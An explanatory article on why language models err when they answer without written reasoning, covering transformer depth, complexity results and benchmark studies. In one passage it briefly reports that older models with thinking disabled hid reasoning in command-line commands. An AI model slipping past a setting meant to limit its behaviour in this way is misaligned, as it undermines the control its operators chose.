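# When language models answer without reasoning first: causes, effects on quality, and how to detect and prevent it

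## What it means for a model to answer directly

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, as does much other software. A model can answer a question immediately or write out intermediate steps first. Researchers call these steps written reasoning, or a chain of thought. An answer with no written reasoning before it is a direct answer. The difference does not matter for many questions, but for others the same model is wrong when it answers directly and right when it writes out the steps. Users who run into the wrong answers often call the model lazy, though the word only describes how the output looks.

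### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To produce one token, the network takes in all the text so far, passes it through its layers in order, and puts out a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One such run is a forward pass. The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and starts the next forward pass on the longer text. In symbols, the probability of a response y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is

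p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

so each token depends on the prompt and on every token already written. Whatever the network works out inside its layers on the way to a token is internal computation, and it leaves no text.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the answer to a question is 1854, split into the tokens "185" and "4". A direct answer consists of those two tokens. A chain of thought might consist of the seven tokens "185", "6", "minus", "2", "equals", "185", "4", of which the last two are the answer.

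*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect of answering directly on an arithmetic problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must say how many it has. The researchers put a solved sample problem before the question. When the sample gave only the result, the model answered 27. When the sample also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

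In the direct reply, the model has to do both the subtraction and the addition inside its layers before it outputs the number. In the worked reply, it writes down the 3, which becomes part of the input, so later forward passes only have to add 6. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) makes this process easy to see by running the model twice. On the first run, the model wrote its steps. The researchers then pasted the question and the steps into a new prompt, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and let the model complete it. In ordinary use, the model writes the steps and uses them to answer within a single response.

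Wei and colleagues also tried prompts that put the reasoning after the answer, and the models did about as well as with no reasoning at all. A response that gives its verdict first and then explains it for three paragraphs is therefore still a direct answer. It is harder to tell whether an essay or a long piece of advice is a direct answer, because the reasoning and the answer may be the same text. Sprague and colleagues had this problem with a benchmark of free-form responses, and had to ask the models for a separate plan before they could compare the two ways of answering.

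### From a prompting technique to a built-in behaviour

Before chain-of-thought prompting had a name, Nye and colleagues had used intermediate computations, which they called scratchpads, mostly on problems about programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022. With no further training, putting eight worked examples in the prompt more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In May, Kojima and colleagues found that a model could reason step by step without the examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the score of one of OpenAI's models from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Developers soon trained models to write out steps, and by 2024,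 according to Sprague and colleagues, systems like ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 did so by default when given a reasoning problem.

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model's better outputs. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialized extension of the step-by-step trick. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 scored 74% on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. The reasoning was now in a thinking block, a marked-off part of the response that the user often cannot see. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) announced what the company called the first hybrid model on the market, which can run with its thinking block on or off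 using the same weights. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented the model as a single system that could respond quickly or think longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 system card*, the system used a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that sends each request to one or the other. By late 2026 some models decide for themselves whether to reason, which is known as adaptive thinking. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, adaptive thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and developers can only set an effort level, which guides how much the model reasons without fixing an amount.

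### Why an answer may arrive without visible steps

Systems from every stage of this history are still in use, so a user who gets an answer with no reasoning shown cannot tell from the answer why the reasoning is missing.

A model may answer directly because someone prevented it from reasoning. A prompt can do this, as when Sprague and colleagues used instructions such as "immediately generate the answer" to collect direct answers for their comparison. The opening of the reply can do it too. Kojima and colleagues' baseline put the words "The answer is" after the question, and a model that continues from there will most likely produce an answer next. An output format with room only for the answer has much the same effect.

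Settings that turn thinking off can work in a similar way. Ronacher (2026) points out in *What Is Reasoning* that reasoning is ordinary text that the model has learned to put in a scratchpad before its final answer. DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek's models, disables thinking by starting the response with the marker that closes the scratchpad. The model then continues as if the reasoning were over. Disabling thinking does not always stop a model from reasoning, however. Ronacher reports that older models with thinking disabled sometimes wrote their reasoning into commands for a computer's command line and discarded the output.

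In other cases the model could have written reasoning first but didn't. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for developers, says that a simple factual question may get no thinking block, that one conversation can contain turns with and without a block, and that no effort level guarantees one on every request. The usual verb for this is "decides", which describes a fairly mechanical process: the model generates either the marker that opens a stretch of reasoning or the marker that opens the final answer, and training has shaped which is more likely after a given request. With a router the user's experience is the same, although the fast model that answered may never have had the option to reason first.

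A direct answer does no harm when it is right. It is a false-short error when it is wrong and the same model would have answered correctly by reasoning first. A wrong direct answer alone doesn't establish a false-short error, because the model might also have failed with reasoning.

The model may also have reasoned out of the user's sight. OpenAI chose not to show o1's raw chain of thought, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the need to keep the text unaltered for monitoring. Its developer interface still withholds the reasoning tokens, though OpenAI bills for them as output. Anthropic shows at most a summary, and many of its models return a thinking block with an empty text field by default. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the summary of a Gemini model's reasoning may be empty because of a setting or because the model did not reason enough to summarize. For OpenAI's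 and Anthropic's models, the token counts returned with a response help show whether the model reasoned, but people using a chat window rarely see them.

### Leaving out part of the work

"Lazy" is also used to describe a different problem, in which a model leaves work unfinished. This use became popular in the last weeks of 2023, when ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had stopped finishing tasks. Griffin (2023) reported in *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy* that someone who asked for code might get a little of it, along with instructions to fill in the rest. On December 8, ChatGPT's account on X replied that OpenAI had not updated the model since November 11 and that the change "certainly isn't intentional" (posts reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable). OpenAI also suggested that only some prompts might be affected and that such patterns could take a long time to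 notice, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*.

On January 25, OpenAI announced a revised GPT-4 Turbo in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), intended to reduce "laziness", meaning failure to complete a task. Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* that Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote in early February that the model "should now be much less lazy". None of these statements includes a cause. Nagpaul also mentions a developer who got shorter replies when the model's prompt implied December instead of May, but this anecdote is weak evidence that the date affects reply length.

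*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, from the coding tool Aider, describes 89 tasks in which the model had to move a function from one place in a file to another. On 12 of them, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a placeholder comment where the code should have been. When Aider had the model write its edits in a format meant for a program to read, without asking it to reason first, the number fell to 4. Telling the model that the user was blind or had no hands made its overall scores worse.

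Omission and direct answering can occur separately. The reply of 27 apples was wrong, but it left out nothing that the question asked for. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) reports the reverse. It defines laziness as cutting a response short or complying with only part of a request. Asked for a 1,000-word analysis, GPT-4o wrote 326 words, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, which writes a chain of thought before it answers, wrote about 130. An added instruction to be exhaustive raised that to 712. The study used three prompts, far too few to establish how common this is, but its results show that a model can reason first and still produce only a fraction of what was asked.

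### Why direct answers exist at all

People often want a direct answer, most obviously because it arrives sooner. Each token needs its own forward pass, and the passes for one response normally run one after another, so the user waits for every token of reasoning before the answer appears. OpenAI says the reasoning on one problem can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem's complexity. It suggests turning reasoning off, in models that allow it, for tasks where delay matters most and reasoning brings no benefit, such as voice, fast information retrieval and classification.

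Reasoning also raises the price, because thinking tokens are billed as output. A sample response in Anthropic's guide contains 348 output tokens, of which 312 are thinking, so nearly nine-tenths of the output charge is for text that the user may never read. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so 20,000 tokens of reasoning cost 80 cents. That is a small price for fixing a hard bug but far too much for sorting an email into a folder, especially when there are a million emails to sort.

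Ronacher observes that reasoning can be long and confusing to read when models reveal it, and he thinks this is probably a good reason to keep it separate from what users normally see. A hidden thinking block solves that problem but doesn't reduce the wait or the bill. People also don't always prefer the answers that reasoning produces. In OpenAI's own comparison, human judges favoured the o1 preview over GPT-4o by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and math, but not on some tasks that were mainly about language. Even in arithmetic, reasoning steps sometimes don't help. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting improved scores very little or lowered them on word problems that took a single operation to solve.

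## Why immediate answers fail on problems with several steps

A language model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces a token. In (17 × 23 − 46) ÷ 5, the steps must happen in order because the subtraction depends on the product and the division depends on the difference. Other calculations can be partly done in parallel. To add 48 and 37, one part of a network can work out that the last digit is 5 while another estimates that the total is in the eighties. Writing out the steps lets the model do more of them in sequence before it answers.

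### How much sequential work fits before the first token

Most current language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. The network keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer updates these lists in two stages. The first stage, attention, brings in information from other positions, and the second transforms the result at each position separately. In chat models, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. A layer processes all the positions of a prompt at once, but the layers run in order because each works on the output of the one below.

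With L layers, information can go through at most L rounds of processing between the prompt and the first output token. A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to work on but adds no rounds. Each token that the model produces enters the bottom layer on the next forward pass, and this loop is the only route from the top of the network back to the bottom. If the model writes T tokens before its answer, it makes T + 1 passes by the time the answer begins, so

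maximum sequential depth ≈ L(T + 1)

A direct answer has no reasoning tokens (T = 0), so it gets L rounds, one per layer. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so its limit is 32 rounds for a direct answer and 32 × 101 = 3,232 for an answer after 100 tokens of written reasoning. Few models will use close to the full amount, since many of their tokens are words such as "so" and "the". An answer several tokens long also gets a little extra depth, because its later tokens come from later passes.

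To answer (17 × 23 − 46) ÷ 5 directly, the model must compute 69 in a single forward pass through its layers. Some layers must produce the equivalent of 17 × 23 = 391, which itself takes several operations (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 3 = 51, 340 + 51 = 391). Later layers must then subtract 46 to get 345, and still later ones must divide by 5. If the layers that are good at division come before the point where 345 is available, the model can't use them, because the pass can't go back. A rough estimate is easier, since about 400 minus about 50, divided by 5, is about 70. To get the 9 in 69, the model needs the last two digits of 345, which it can't compute without the last two digits of the product.

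In a written solution, the model first produces "17 × 23 = 391". The number 391 is now part of the input, so every later pass can use it from the lowest layer up. For the next line, the model only has to compute 391 − 46. Once it has written 345, it only has to compute 345 ÷ 5, and it can use every layer for the division. If the multiplication is too hard to do in one pass, the model can first write the partial products, 340 and 51.

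The number of steps a person would take is only a rough guide to the depth a network needs. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven additions, but a network that adds them in pairs, then keeps adding the totals in pairs, needs three rounds. Training can therefore find methods with fewer sequential steps than the ones taught in school, if the layers are wide enough to hold several partial results at once.

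### What the theorems establish

Complexity theory, which studies how much work problems require as they grow, makes this limit precise. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each take in bits and output one. A circuit family in the class TC⁰ has a fixed depth regardless of input length. Its gates compute AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half of the inputs are 1), and the number of gates may grow only polynomially with input length.

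A transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. This result covers yes-or-no questions about a string of n tokens and assumes that the network stores numbers with at most about log n bits of precision. The proof replaces each operation inside a layer with a small circuit and joins these circuits. Since the number of layers doesn't grow with the input, the depth of the combined circuit doesn't either.

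Written steps extend what a transformer can compute if there are enough of them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma, 2024) and work by Merrill and Sabharwal from the same year showed that a transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of steps is proportional to log n. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that with polynomially many steps, transformers with an idealized form of attention can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In their construction, each written token records one step of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer. To find what the machine's memory holds at a location, the transformer looks back to the record of the machine's last visit there.

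As of August 2026, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody had proved that P contains any problem outside TC⁰, although researchers generally believe that it does. If the two classes were equal, a fixed-depth transformer with enough width could in principle solve every problem in P without writing anything first. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives an example that depends on this kind of belief. Under standard assumptions, no fixed-depth transformer can directly decide, for networks of every size, whether two points are connected, such as two stations on a rail map. The list of open questions is changing quickly. In October 2026, Fortnow reported in *Open No More* that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, several of them about complexity.

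One lower bound needs no unproved assumption. In 2024 Chen, Peng and Wu considered a chain of L lookups in which each result determines where to look next. They proved that a transformer with L layers can't carry out the chain in one pass when

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads in a layer (the parts that fetch information in parallel), d is how many numbers each head handles, p is the number of bits per number, and n is the length of the prompt. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, worked out when this condition would hold for real models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the prompt would need more than 10^(10^34) tokens.

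These theorems can't be used to predict whether a model will fail on a word problem of a hundred tokens, because they concern inputs that grow without limit and whether any setting of the network's weights could handle all of them. Kurtulush labels the word problems in GSM8K "P-complete", meaning they are among the hardest problems in P, but this fits only a hypothetical version with no limit on the number of steps. The real problems have two to eight steps and numbers of modest size. A fixed-depth network could in principle solve them all, though training may not have produced such a network. Similarly, a proof that some transformer can solve a problem by writing steps doesn't guarantee that a particular model will write good ones.

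### Accuracy by number of steps

Measurements on real models show the pattern the depth argument suggests. Kurtulush tested three models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 in two sizes and Llama 3.1 8B, on 800 problems from GSM8K and 800 from MATH, a set of competition problems. None of the models has a hidden reasoning phase. For direct answers, the prompt asked for the result alone, and the software cut off the output after 32 tokens on GSM8K and 64 on MATH. For written reasoning, the limit was 2,048 tokens. Kurtulush then sorted the problems by length, using the number of calculator steps in the reference solutions for GSM8K and the number of equations as a stand-in for steps on MATH. The largest model, Qwen 2.5 32B, scored as follows.

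| Accuracy (%) | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–6 steps | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
| GSM8K, written reasoning | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| MATH, direct | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, written reasoning | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

Direct accuracy on GSM8K drops by two-thirds between problems with two or three steps and problems with four to six, while accuracy with written reasoning hardly changes. The last GSM8K column covers only 14 problems, so 7.1% is one correct answer. In the first column, written reasoning adds 44 points on problems with one step, which is puzzling because Wei and colleagues found little or no benefit on single-operation problems. Part of the difference may be because a single calculator step can contain more than one operation.

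The gap is unlikely to come from memorized answers. Kurtulush repeated the test on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems but keeps their structure, and written reasoning still added 60 to 65 points for each model. Training that accustomed these models to writing steps may explain part of the gap, but an older result that Kurtulush cites suggests it doesn't explain all of it. Cobbe and colleagues, who created GSM8K, trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, and it got 5.2% right, compared with 20.6% when they trained it to write the steps.

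Neither experiment isolates the effect of depth. A model that writes 500 tokens does more sequential work than one that answers at once, but it also does far more computation in total. Kurtulush acknowledges that total computation could explain the results equally well.

### Questions that chain facts together

The same pattern appears in questions with almost no arithmetic. A multi-hop question requires several facts, each determining what to look for next. To name the film adapted from a novel by a certain author, a model must first identify the novel. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound...*, built 7,200 such questions with one to four hops, using invented facts that models could not know from training. Each question came with a text of 500 to 10,000 tokens that contained the necessary facts among many similar but irrelevant sentences.

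The researchers tested two Qwen3 models with several prompts and scored the answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for overlapping words. The table shows the scores of the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, first averaged over all text lengths, then for the shortest texts alone.

| Hops | Direct, all texts | Step by step, all texts | Direct, 500 tokens | Step by step, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
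| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.94 |

The averages reflect text length as well as the number of hops, since a long text makes each fact harder to find whether or not the model reasons first. On the short texts, which more nearly isolate the effect of the hops, step-by-step answers stayed almost perfect up to four hops, while direct answers fell from 0.98 to 0.12. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, did better when answering two-hop questions directly, averaging 0.52 over all texts. At four hops, its direct answers averaged only 0.09, compared with 0.57 for its step-by-step answers.

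The texts also presented the facts out of order. In a two-hop question the second fact came before the first, so the network processed it before anything in the text showed which of many similar sentences would matter. This makes the test hard for direct answers. Qwen3 models can run with or without thinking, and Wan and colleagues do not report whether it was off. If it was on for some direct answers, the true gap is probably larger.

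Their own explanation concerns information instead of depth. If β is the number of bits of uncertainty about the answer and C is the number of bits that the model's output can carry, then, when all the candidate answers are about equally likely,

accuracy ≤ min(1, (C + 1) / β)

The researchers use "single-pass" to mean a single call to the model, including any reasoning it writes, so the bound also applies to step-by-step answers and does little to explain why direct answers fail. Two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry 33 bits, more than the roughly 20 needed to pick one name out of a million. Strictly speaking, a text that contains all the evidence leaves no uncertainty about the answer. The researchers estimated β and C by fitting the formula to the scores. For direct answers, the best fit lay at the edge of the range they searched, so the curves are better treated as describing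 the decline than as explaining it.

In that test, the model could have failed simply because it missed a fact in the text. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) separates knowing the facts from combining them. The benchmark has 967 hand-checked four-hop questions, each with four answer options and a breakdown into single-hop questions. One question asks which party was founded in the home country of the author of *Candida* a certain number of years before 1968, where that number is how many different three-member committees a group of seven can form. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, the number of committees is 35, and the party founded in 1933 is Fine Gael.

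Answering directly, GPT-5.4 chose the right option 49% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 55%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 45% and Qwen3-Max 49%. With written reasoning, all four scored between 71% and 73%. Gu and colleagues also found that even when a model had answered all four component questions correctly, direct accuracy averaged only about 60%, and written reasoning added 21.9 points. The models could supply each fact separately but often failed to combine them. When a model had three of the four components wrong, written reasoning made almost no difference (−0.7 points), since the model had little correct information to combine.

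The 60% may slightly understate how well the models combine what they know, because the component questions were also multiple-choice and a lucky guess could count as a known fact. The benefit of reasoning was less consistent when models had to write the answer themselves. With reasoning, GPT-5.4's rate of exact matches rose from 22.9% to 27.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 20.7% to 14.8%. These figures are harder to interpret because exact matching counts a right answer in different words as wrong.

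### What happens inside a direct answer

In a simple account, the network solves a multi-hop question in order, with lower layers finding the first intermediate fact and higher layers using it to find the next. Several earlier studies, mostly of two-hop questions, supported this account. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions with up to four hops, using two fairly small models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B.

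Researchers used a method called Patchscopes to see what the network had worked out at a given point. It copies the internal state at one position and layer into a placeholder in a different prompt, then lets the model continue from there. If the continuation names Ireland, for example, the copied state contained information about Ireland. When the models answered correctly, their internal states often contained the intermediate facts, even though the models never wrote them down.

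The order in which the intermediate facts and the final answer became readable changed with the number of hops. On two-hop questions in Llama 3, the intermediate fact became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the position of the question's subject, and the final answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. This fits the simple picture in which the model finds the intermediate fact first and then uses it to find the answer. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate fact it supposedly depended on, which appeared at layer 5.6.

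Liu and colleagues conclude that the lower layers recall many related facts at once, including some from late in the chain, and that attention in higher layers selects the one that fits. When they disturbed the internal states at various positions, the probability of the right answer fell, which suggests that the model uses some of this early recall. A model that works this way can answer a four-hop question without four rounds of lookup, but it depends on the right answer standing out from everything else the question brings up.

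That seems to become less reliable as the chain grows. When Llama 3 could answer every single-hop part of a question, it got the full question right 59% of the time at two hops and 41% at both three and four. GPT-J's share fell from 44% to 27% to 19%. Both models are old, and readings from the lowest layers are noisy, although the researchers checked them with filters. The study also covers only recalling facts, and networks may handle arithmetic differently.

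### Adding text without adding depth

If so much can happen in parallel, a model might not need written steps, only more tokens to process before it answers. Claude Opus 4.5 provides some evidence for this. It solved 45% of 907 mostly easy competition math problems when it had to answer immediately. The score rose to 51% when the prompt either included the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer or repeated the problem several times. Placeholder Latin worked as well as the numbers, and rows of dots worked nearly as well.

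The model did not write this filler text, which contained nothing about the solution. The difference was far too consistent across problems to be chance. Changing how the prompt described the filler had almost no effect, which counts against the idea that the model was just responding to a hint that the problem was hard. Earlier models could not use filler this way without special training, and Claude 3 Opus was the first to show a measurable benefit.

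The depth argument allows for such gains. Each additional position runs through all L layers and can draw on the problem that came before it, so the network can keep more partial results at once for later positions to combine. This may also let the network use a shallower method, such as adding eight numbers in pairs. Repeating the problem also lets every word in the second copy draw on the whole of the first, whereas the opening words of the first copy can't draw on anything that comes after them.

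Filler tokens do not lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps. Later positions can use a result from layer 10 of a filler position only from layer 11 onward, and they cannot use a result from the top layer at all. Because the filler is fixed in advance, the network's output at those positions is discarded instead of returning to the bottom layer as a written 391 would. The L in the formula stays the same, and so does T, because T counts only the tokens that the model writes itself.

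According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), widening the layers of a fixed-depth transformer takes it beyond TC⁰ only if the width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length, which is impractical. Filler text also adds room for parallel computation, but adding polynomially many filler tokens leaves the network's depth fixed, so the TC⁰ limit still applies.

With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems. When it answered directly, its score was about 45 points lower, and adding filler or repetition recovered about 6 of those points. Much of that gain may have come from better arithmetic, and the experiment can't show whether extra text helps with other parts of a problem.

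Training can improve direct answers too. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 machine-generated four-hop questions. Without any instruction to reason step by step, its score on their benchmark rose from 25.7%, roughly what guessing would give, to 53.6%. At least on questions of this length, part of the apparent architectural limit is due to what the model hasn't learned.

### Adding depth without writing

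One can also do the opposite and give a network more sequential passes without having it write anything. A method called Coconut feeds the internal state from the end of one pass back in as the next input, where a written token would normally go. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) compares it with ordinary written reasoning, using scores from Hao and colleagues (2024). On GSM8K, a model that answered directly scored 16.5%, one that used Coconut scored 34.1%, and one that wrote its steps scored 42.9%.

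Coconut thus closed about two-thirds of the gap without written steps, which is hard to explain unless the extra passes account for much of the improvement. The comparison is imperfect because Coconut's responses were only about a third as long as the written ones, and its training began with written steps that were gradually replaced. Without that gradual training, its score fell to 14.4%.

Zou and colleagues argue that the rest of the advantage comes from writing itself. Suppose a network's internal state points to 391 but is slightly off. When the model writes 391, the small error disappears, because the next pass starts from the exact token. A method that passes the internal state along unchanged also passes along the error, and these errors can add up over several steps. Their theorem is nearly true by definition, since it considers only errors too small to change which token the model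 writes. If an error is large enough to change the token, the model writes the wrong number, and every later step can build on it.

Written reasoning also commits the model to one path at a time. On ProsQA, a logic benchmark where the model must choose among many possible routes to a conclusion, written reasoning scored 77.5%, barely above the 76.7% for direct answers. Coconut, which can keep several routes open in its internal state, scored 97.0%.

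## Which tasks lose accuracy without written reasoning

Models are clearly less accurate on long calculations and multi-hop questions when they answer directly. Most requests are harder to classify because it isn't obvious how many dependent steps a network needs to find the flaw in an argument, for example, or to write a short program. Researchers have compared answers with and without written reasoning on a wide range of tasks. Their results let a user make a fair guess from the request alone about whether reasoning will help, though on some tasks it made the answers worse.

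### The 2024 baseline

In the broadest comparison, Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that had tested chain-of-thought prompting against direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Written reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three categories, the average score rose from 45.5 without reasoning to 56.9 with it, while across all the others it rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

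Published papers may overrepresent tasks where reasoning helps, but the researchers' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Written reasoning raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. It made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

Sprague and colleagues explain the split by whether a problem translates naturally into a formal system with agreed rules, as 12 × 4 does. The dataset CommonsenseQA includes a question that does not translate this way, about where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and the model has nothing to calculate by writing out steps.

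The same split appears within MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. The researchers sorted its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from reasoning. On the rest, direct answers were almost exactly as accurate as those with reasoning. A user can't always sort questions this way beforehand, because the sign may appear only in the response, but can often tell from a question whether working it out would involve an equation.

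Written reasoning also improves accuracy on some questions without equations. Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models on 13 datasets from the categories where reasoning usually made little difference, and found a statistically significant gain in 59 of the 182 comparisons. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 26 of the 59, mostly because of their mathematical questions. Ten of the models gained on StrategyQA and six on MuSR, both of which were designed to need several steps. MuSR includes murder mysteries where the culprit must have motive, means and opportunity. Reasoning also helped on a set of ethics questions in MMLU, apparently because each one requires verdicts on two situations, which the model has to combine.

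To find out which part of the work benefits from written reasoning, the researchers had models first turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a Python program. On many datasets, models that answered directly from the plan got less than half of the usual gain. They did much better when they worked through the plan step by step, and usually best when a separate program executed it. Most of the benefit therefore comes from carrying out steps and keeping track of the results, which is consistent with the depth argument. A model that can run code may need less written reasoning for a long calculation, although the code is itself a set of written steps.

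A small average gain doesn't mean that direct answers are safe. Let F be the share of questions with a false-short error, and R the share that the model gets right directly but wrong after reasoning. Then

accuracy with reasoning − direct accuracy = F − R

Sprague and colleagues' averages don't show how many answers reasoning fixes and how many it spoils. A gain of 0.7 points could mean that reasoning fixes 0.7% of the answers and spoils none, or that it fixes 10.7% and spoils 10%.

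### What later tests changed

The evidence on written reasoning seems least consistent for multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Sprague and colleagues found that written reasoning brought no overall gain on MuSiQue, a benchmark of such questions, whereas it clearly helped the newer models that Gu and colleagues tested. The answer format may explain part of the disagreement, because those gains came from multiple-choice questions and MuSiQue requires models to write their own answers.

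Hybrid models allow a cleaner comparison because only the thinking setting changes. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 this way. The table shows their accuracy without tools.

| Accuracy (%) | 8B, thinking off | 8B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 18.3 | 36.7 | 21.7 | 45.0 |
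| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 44.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 | 61.1 |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop questions) | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| GAIA (tasks that usually need tools) | 4.8 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

Accuracy in mathematics doubled, in line with the baseline. The gain in science was smaller but still useful, and many physics and chemistry questions involve calculation. Reasoning helped little on MuSiQue and GAIA because the models often lacked the necessary facts. With thinking off, the models may also have written some steps in their visible replies, in which case the table understates how much accuracy they lose when they answer without any written steps.

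### The same question 25 times

Average accuracy also doesn't show how reliably a model answers any one question. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report. They asked eight models each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times under each of three conditions. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, and another told it to think step by step. The third condition left out both instructions and the answer format that the other two required. Besides average accuracy, they counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 attempts, in at least 90% of them and in at least 51%.

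In the five models with no built-in reasoning phase, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy compared with the direct prompt. The gain was 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the smallest, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. But the number of questions answered correctly every time fell for three of the five models, by as much as 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It rose by 10.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and didn't change significantly for GPT-4o.

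A model's average accuracy can improve while the number of questions it gets right in all 25 attempts falls, because a single error disqualifies a question. If its accuracy on an easy question drops from 100% to 96%, its chance of answering correctly 25 times in a row drops to 0.96²⁵, or about 36%. Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps with difficult questions but can introduce occasional errors on questions the model would otherwise get right. These errors matter less to someone who takes a majority vote over several responses than to a company that runs the same routine check thousands of times and needs the right result each time.

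The other three models have built-in reasoning. The step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the effects of adding an instruction to models that already reason, so they don't measure how much reasoning itself helps. The instruction made these models' responses 20–80% slower, adding 10 to 20 seconds per request, compared with 35–600%, or 5 to 15 seconds, for the models without built-in reasoning.

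Many of the models without built-in reasoning also wrote some steps when the prompt didn't specify how to answer. Meincke and colleagues report that asking such models to think step by step had little effect. Telling them to answer without explanation can lower accuracy, because it removes steps they would otherwise have written. A user who adds "just give me the answer" to get a shorter reply may therefore get a less accurate one.

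### Learning a rule from examples

On some tasks, direct answers are better on average. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine sets of puzzles. Each prompt gives a few inputs with their outputs, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. A very simple puzzle might turn 2 5 9 into 9 5 2 and 4 1 7 into 7 1 4, so 3 8 6 should become 6 8 3. The real puzzles used grids of symbols, lists of numbers and translations into artificial languages.

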